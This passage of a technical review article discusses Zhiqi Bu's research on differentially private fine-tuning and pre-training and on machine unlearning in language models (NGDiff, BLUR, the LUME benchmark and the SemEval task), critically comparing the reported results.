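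The team measured how much time each change saved when training RoBERTa-large on a set of question pairs. Training all parameters with ghost clipping took 119 minutes per epoch. Freezing the weights reduced this to 80 minutes, and no longer storing the activations reduced it to 63. The spare memory allowed larger batches, cutting the time to 43 minutes.

Some newer models, including Meta's LLaMA, have no bias terms. Bu and colleagues suggest adding them before fine-tuning. They tried this on ResNet-18, whose convolutional layers lack biases, in a task that involved predicting 40 attributes of a face. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%, still below the 88.4% reached with full private fine-tuning.

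### The RBC Borealis interview

Bu presented DP-BiTFiT to a wider audience in an interview with RBC Borealis, the main record of his views outside his papers. The interview is undated, but he was working at AWS and mentions ChatGPT, so it took place no earlier than the end of 2022. His main concern was memorisation in language models. He said that anyone choosing a private training method should weigh time, memory, the number of parameters to train and the loss of accuracy compared with non-private training. He called differential privacy research "a high priority" and urged both companies and researchers to emphasise it more. He discussed privacy and efficiency but not the wider risks or regulation of AI.

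He quoted two speed-ups for DP-BiTFiT, with different baselines. By operation count, it is 1.5 times faster than *non-private* full fine-tuning, since it needs two large multiplications instead of three. The "up to 30 times" figure compares it with *private* full fine-tuning and is the top of a range that starts at two. That comparison leaves out book-keeping, a private method that also needs only about three large multiplications, so DP-BiTFiT is in theory only about 1.5 times faster than book-keeping.

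Bu also said that the method makes the gap between private and non-private training almost disappear. The version of the paper published in 2024 gives these results for ε = 8:

| Model and task | All parameters, non-private | All parameters, private | Biases only, non-private | Biases only, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, restaurant texts | 69.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT2-medium, restaurant texts | 68.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 61.0 |
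| GPT2-large, restaurant texts | 66.8 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, sentence pairs | 85.9 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence pairs | 90.3 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 88.3 |

The GPT2 rows give BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The RoBERTa rows give percentage accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

His claim is roughly right for GPT2-large, and for RoBERTa if the comparison is with non-private training of the biases. But someone who didn't need privacy would probably train all the parameters, and compared with that, DP-BiTFiT loses 8.9 points on GPT2-small, 1.6 on GPT2-large and 2 to 3 on RoBERTa. The gap narrows as GPT2 grows, as Bu said, though about a third of the narrowing comes from a fall in the non-private score. The result also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, a large vision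 transformer does better with private training of the biases (90.2%) than of all parameters (87.7%), while ResNet-18 loses about three points on recognising smiles.

### Private pre-training

All these results come from fine-tuning a model that learned from public data without privacy protection. Private fine-tuning does not protect the people in that data, whose details a language model can also memorise. Training privately from the start works much worse. At ε = 8, a privately trained GPT2 scores about 24 BLEU on the restaurant task when it starts from random parameters and about 63 when it starts from the pre-trained model.

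Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, explain the difference by estimating how much one step reduces the loss. With the best possible learning rate, the expected improvement per example is

½‖G‖⁴ / (B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²·tr(H)/(Bc²))

G is the true gradient, B is the batch size, Σ is the spread of the per-sample gradients, and c is the average clipping factor. H describes the curvature of the loss, and tr(H) is the sum of the curvature in all directions. Only the last term in the denominator comes from the privacy noise. Noise harms training more where the loss curves sharply, because even a small step in the wrong direction raises the loss. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but increases the first term, so beyond a certain batch size each example contributes less.

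The team measured these terms while training a vision transformer. In pre-training, the curvature rose within five epochs and stayed high until about the fortieth, while in fine-tuning it fell quickly. They concluded that a model could train briefly on public data to get through the difficult part, then switch to private training. The formula assumes that clipping barely changes the gradient's direction, which fits their experiments but not the lopsided batches Bu had studied earlier.

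They began with a model trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, which they treated as public, then trained it privately on 11 million images from the larger ImageNet collection. A program can switch between the phases when performance on public validation data stops improving, without using any of the privacy budget. In a test with about 11,000 classes, the final model classified 41.5% of images correctly at ε = 8 and 39.8% at ε = 2. The best non-private models reach about 47%.

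The private phase raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with only ten labelled examples per class from 47.3%, for the public starting model, to 65.3%. ViP, an earlier privately pre-trained model, reached 41.0%. The advantage over the starting model almost disappeared when fine-tuning was also private, with ε = 8 in both phases. After fine-tuning on the full CIFAR-100 training set, the new model scored 85.0% and the starting model 84.7%. With ε = 2 in both phases, the new model scored 81.1%, below the starting model's 82.7%.

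The main comparison with ViP also overstates the lead of Bu and colleagues' model. They report a lead of 21.9 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but they trained all the parameters of their own model and only the last layer of ViP. When only the last layer of each model is trained, the lead is 11 points. On Places365, a collection of images of scenes, the lead falls from 9.6 points to 6.9. ViP also used synthetic images in the phase of its training without privacy protection, so that phase exposed no real photographs.

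They tested privacy with an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. The attack was right 51.3% of the time at ε = 8, close to the 50% expected from blind guessing. But it was right only 53.8% of the time on a version trained without noise, so it was too weak to show much about how well the noise protected the data.

The method also depends on public data that needs no protection. Bu and colleagues write that web data can contain faces, addresses and phone numbers even after filtering. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini had argued in a 2022 position paper that people may have put information online for a limited purpose, or never agreed to its publication. In their view, calling a model "private" when it has learned from such data without protection could mislead the public and weaken trust in differential privacy. They also objected that common tests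 use private data that closely resembles the public data. ImageNet and CIFAR both consist of everyday photographs, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on hospital records. Limiting public data to a tenth of the total reduces the number of people exposed, but those people still have no privacy guarantee.

Google avoided the problem with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. It trained the model from scratch with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, without a public phase. Google compared VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection.

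## Unlearning in language models as an optimisation problem

Bu's unlearning papers from Amazon all study approximate unlearning, which edits a trained model to reduce the influence of the data to be forgotten (the forget set). Retraining without that data is exact but usually takes too much compute, and developers have to apply differential privacy before or during training. Approximate unlearning usually comes without a proof of how much influence remains, so developers have to rely on tests.

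In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) train a base model with differential privacy and store it, then fine-tune it on the raw data to recover the accuracy lost to privacy. When a deletion request arrives, they return to the stored base model and fine-tune it on only the remaining data. The deleted record can then affect the result only through the base model, where ε limits its influence. In their experiments, this took about half as much computation as retraining and gave similar performance. The guarantee weakens as ε grows or as a request covers more records, and the method doesn't help with a model already trained without privacy.

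### Normalised gradient difference

The simplest form of approximate unlearning is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can continue until the model produces nonsense for every input. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Each step subtracts η(g_R − g_F) from the parameters, where g_R and g_F are the gradients of the loss on the retain and forget sets and η is a small step size.

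The longer gradient dominates this difference. Suppose g_R is (1, 0) and g_F is (6, 8), which has length 10. The difference is (−5, −8). For a small step, each loss changes by −η times the dot product of its gradient with this difference. The forget loss rises by 94η, but the retain loss also rises, by 5η, which means the model is losing knowledge it should keep.

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, divide each gradient by its own length before subtracting:

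g = g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖

They call the method NGDiff. In the example, g is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). The retain loss now falls by 0.4η and the forget loss rises by 4η.

This works for almost any pair of gradients. If φ is the angle between them, the dot product of g_R with g is ‖g_R‖(1 − cos φ), and the dot product of g_F with g is −‖g_F‖(1 − cos φ). Unless the gradients point in the same direction, cos φ is below 1, so a small enough step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. If they do point in the same direction, the two halves of g cancel and the model does not change. Progress is slow when they point in nearly the same direction, as they may if the two sets contain similar text.

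The team also argues that any method in this family ends at a Pareto optimum, a model that cannot get better on one set without getting worse on the other. The proof assumes that training always stops at the best possible solution, but neural networks do not guarantee this, and the forget loss has no maximum. Bu and his co-authors acknowledge that even a true Pareto optimum could be useless, since a model that has memorised both sets perfectly is one.

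Xiaomeng Jin, a student at the University of Illinois, worked on the method as an Amazon intern. The preprint lists Bu first and marks the two as equal contributors, while the NAACL proceedings and Bu's ACL Anthology page list Jin first. The other authors were Bhanukiran Vinzamuri and Anil Ramakrishna of Amazon, and three professors who worked there part-time: Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA, Volkan Cevher of EPFL in Lausanne and Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota. All seven also worked on the benchmark and competition described below.

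### Choosing the step size

The guarantee holds only for small steps, and unlearning is sensitive to their size. With NGDiff on Phi-1.5, a language model with about a billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.00001 left the model's memory of the forget set almost intact, while 0.0001 halved its score on the retain set.

NGDiff therefore uses a rule that Bu and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method*, developed for training in general. Along any one direction, the loss near the current parameters looks roughly like a parabola, and three points determine a parabola. The computer already knows the current loss L₀. It also measures L₋ after a trial step forward of size η, and L₊ after an equal step backward. The lowest point of the parabola then lies at

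η* = (η/2) · (L₊ − L₋)/(L₊ − 2L₀ + L₋)

If the current loss is 2.0, the forward step gives 1.8 and the backward step gives 2.4, then η* is 1.5η, so the next step should be 50% longer than the trial steps. The two trials need only forward passes, which take less computation than gradients. Earlier researchers had published an equivalent rule for plain SGD, and Bu and Xu extended it to other optimisers, such as Adam.

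For unlearning, the team fits the parabola to the retain loss alone. Including the forget set would favour steps that undo the forgetting. If the parabola for the forget loss also opened upwards, a step chosen to maximise that loss would be infinitely long. The team updates the learning rate every ten steps, which they report adds less than 7% to the computation.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

TOFU is a test set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Bu, Jin and their co-authors fine-tuned five models on all of it, then tried to make them forget a tenth of it. For each method, the table gives a score on the forget set, where lower is better, followed by one on the retain set, where higher is better. Both scores measure overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. All five models started at about 100 on both.

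| Model | Gradient difference | NPO | Loss normalisation | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.7 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 43.2 / 75.2 | 2.4 / 74.7 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.1 / 30.5 | 1.7 / 11.4 | 5.5 / 52.1 | 2.1 / 42.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.1 / 25.0 | 3.1 / 13.6 | 2.2 / 37.6 | 4.6 / 79.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.1 / 32.4 | 70.9 / 68.2 | 1.0 / 26.4 | 0.2 / 72.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 34.1 | 25.9 / 92.5 | 0.9 / 99.6 |

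Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, and pushes less hard as they become improbable. Loss normalisation divides each loss by its current value. The team set two separate thresholds for success: a forget score below 10 and a retain score of at least 70% of its original value. NGDiff met both on four of the five models, and no other method did so on any. On the fifth, Falcon-1B, loss normalisation also met the forget threshold and had a higher retain score than NGDiff.

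Only NGDiff used the automatic learning rate in these runs, but this accounts for just part of its lead. With hand-picked rates on Phi-1.5, NGDiff scored 61 points on the retain set and gradient difference scored 31. The automatic rate raised NGDiff's score to 75 but lowered gradient difference's score to 3.

The comparison with NPO is less fair. The version of NPO that Bu and colleagues give has no term for the retain set, so nothing protects the model's other knowledge. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, this version scored zero on every measure with Llama2-7B, while NGDiff kept 55.6 of the original 64.6 points on retained knowledge. When Reisizadeh and colleagues later added a retain term to NPO and ran their own test on the same benchmark, NGDiff led by only 41.8 to 37.5.

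NGDiff removed the exact wording of the forgotten articles from Llama2-7B more thoroughly than the facts in them. The score for continuing the articles word for word fell from 56.1 to 3.6, but the score for answering questions about them fell only from 75.5 to 45.5. On two smaller models, the retain score fell from 37.2 to 0.1 (Phi-1.5) and from 38.6 to 2.5 (Falcon-1B). The paper says that NGDiff "still performs well" on these models, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

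### LUME and the SemEval competition

News articles and famous books make awkward test material, because the same facts also appear elsewhere. A model may forget a Harry Potter novel and still know the plot from Wikipedia. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, built a benchmark that consists mostly of invented text. It has three tasks:

- 393 short stories, which another language model wrote
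- 405 biographies of invented people, with made-up phone numbers, home addresses and US social security numbers
- 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia

In each task, about half of the documents are to be forgotten and half are to be kept. The team fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, until they had memorised all the documents. The tests require an unlearned model to complete a document and answer questions about it. They also include MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to predict whether a text was in its training data. Guessing would give an attack score of 0.5.

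None of the four methods tested made the model forget the forget set while keeping the retain set. On the 7B model, gradient ascent and a variant that penalises changes in the model's predictions reduced performance on both sets to zero. Gradient difference did the same at first, but the model then slowly relearned the retain set. NPO damaged the model less, but the attack could still recognise texts from the forget set after ten passes through the data. With gradient difference, the attack score fell below 0.5, which also leaks information, because an attacker could reverse the guess. The paper describes NGDiff in an appendix but reports no results for it.

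The same team opened the problem to outsiders in a competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report more than 100 submissions from 24 teams at over 30 institutions. Teams had to submit code instead of finished models so that the organisers could keep the test documents secret and prevent teams from retraining OLMo on the retain set alone. The final score averaged three parts: forgetting and keeping the right documents, resisting the membership attack, and MMLU.

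AILS-NTUA won with both model sizes. On the 7B model it scored 0.706, compared with 0.487 for the runner-up, ZJUKLAB. The winners used ordinary gradient difference but trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model. They worked through the forget set in chunks, mixing each with a larger sample of the retain set. Training only the adapters shortened each pass, so the team could fit in more passes and more retain data before the time limit.

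ZJUKLAB merged two models, one that had forgotten too much and one that had forgotten too little. It beat the winner on the documents (0.944 to 0.827) and on MMLU, but scored 0.048 out of 1 on the membership attack. The organisers took this as a sign that information remained, but their formula penalises deviations from 0.5 in either direction. The figure therefore fits an attack score of about 0.98 or about 0.02, and the second would mean that the model had forgotten too much. The team warns in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that attack scores and word overlap are not enough to establish successful unlearning.

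A third team, SHA256, would have won with 0.711, but the organisers disqualified it because its model scored 0.275 on MMLU, below their minimum of 0.371. Guessing gives about 0.25, so the model had almost no general knowledge left. Even the winner's model fell from 0.494 to 0.443 on MMLU and produced garbage in response to certain prompts. One team used NGDiff with the automatic learning rate and came last of the eleven teams in the organisers' ranked overview of methods. This is weak evidence against the method, because it was a single entry and many teams could not test their code on hardware like the organisers', but it is one of the few trials of NGDiff by people who did not develop it.

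### BLUR: forgetting first

NGDiff gives forgetting and retaining equal priority, while BLUR, which Bu, Hong and others presented at the EACL conference in 2026, puts forgetting first. They reason that someone legally required to delete data can accept a somewhat worse model but not an incomplete deletion. They therefore look for the model with the lowest retain loss among those that minimise the forget loss. They say the reverse order worked less well, but give no results for it.

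Here the forget loss is defined so that it falls as the model forgets. If p is its gradient, BLUR moves the parameters against

u = γp + g_R − (p·g_R/‖p‖²)·p

The last two terms are the component of the retain gradient perpendicular to p. To first order, training on the retain set therefore does not affect forgetting, and the forget loss falls by ηγ‖p‖² whatever g_R is.

BLUR does not protect the retain loss in this way. In the earlier example, p is (−6, −8) if the forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. The part of g_R at right angles to p is (0.64, −0.48). With γ = 1, u is (−5.36, −8.48), and the retain loss rises by 5.36η. With γ = 0.1, u is (0.04, −1.28), and the retain loss falls very slightly. A BLUR user still has to choose the weight γ, while NGDiff improves both losses without one.

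Reisizadeh and colleagues justify their order of priorities with an experiment and a toy problem. In the experiment, the forget and retain gradients of NPO mostly conflicted, and a fixed weight let the priority switch back and forth. The toy problem is less convincing. Its main aim is to minimise |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is at its minimum anywhere from −1 to 1, and its secondary aim is to minimise (θ − 2)². The two-level method picks θ = 1. A weighted sum gives the same answer for every finite weight of 1 or more on the main aim, although the paper suggests that it does not do so reliably.

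In the main tests, BLUR used NPO's forget loss. These are the results for Llama2-7B on MUSE-News:

| Method | Word-for-word recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 107.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.0 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 109.4 |
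| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 109.5 |
| BLUR | 0.0 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 109.5 |

BLUR's advertised gains over NGDiff are 19% in forgetting and 11.7% in usefulness. The forgetting figure assumes that less knowledge of the forget set is always better. If the aim is instead to match a retrained model, which scores 33.1, NGDiff is slightly closer at 35.7 than BLUR at 29.0. The privacy column compares a membership attack on each model with the same attack on the retrained one, so it should be zero. Both methods score 109.5 because they make the forgotten articles look so unfamiliar that the attack can reveal their removal.

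One test on TOFU used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a tenth of the data to be forgotten. Each unlearned model was compared statistically with a model never trained on that tenth, and a higher p-value meant weaker evidence of a difference. The p-value was 0.91 for BLUR, 0.08 for NPO and 0.005 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. General performance fell from 0.60 to 0.55 with BLUR and to 0.58 with SimNPO.

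BLUR did best on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Combined with the loss functions of an existing method, RMU, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU alone cut it to 31.2%. Both lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to about 57%.

### Suppression and removal

A model that answers at chance level after unlearning may still contain the knowledge. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024; shorter version at NeurIPS 2025), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of data from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. They argue that most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress it. If a law requires removal, suppression probably won't satisfy it, although lawyers still disagree about whether the European right to be forgotten covers trained models.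 The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an adversarial evaluation that found current methods, like ordinary safety training, mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

Bogen and colleagues add that removing information from the training data does not guarantee that it will stay out of a model's output either. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. An image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse can learn his appearance from people's holiday photographs. So somebody has to decide which data count as "about" Mickey Mouse, because no algorithm can settle that question.

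Bu and his co-authors answer the part of this critique about side effects. NGDiff and BLUR reduce the damage to other knowledge, and LUME measures it. LUME and MUSE also use membership attacks to test for traces of the deleted data that a model's answers may not reveal, though BLUR and NGDiff do badly on that measure on MUSE-News. The papers take the forget set as given and don't address how to choose what to delete. That choice is easy in LUME because information about its invented people appears nowhere else. Bu and his co-authors acknowledge in the NGDiff paper that their method cannot always guarantee removal.

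*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with BLUR, later showed that BLUR's forgetting is fragile. Most benchmarks have the model choose the most probable word at each step, while deployed chatbots usually choose among likely words at random. The researchers therefore asked unlearned models the same question many times and scored the most revealing answer. With almost every method, forgotten content came back more often as the number of attempts grew. If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, 64 independent attempts have a 47% chance of revealing it at least once. The paper also proposes repeatedly adding a model's most revealing answers to the forget set during unlearning, which reduced leaks on TOFU almost to zero over 128 attempts.

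One of their examples also supports the point about phone numbers. The question was about the new number of a Polish bus route, 669, which was in the forget set. BLUR's model gave the right number in at least one of 64 attempts, but so did the model retrained without the forget set. A correct answer in such a test therefore does not prove that the deleted data still influence the model.
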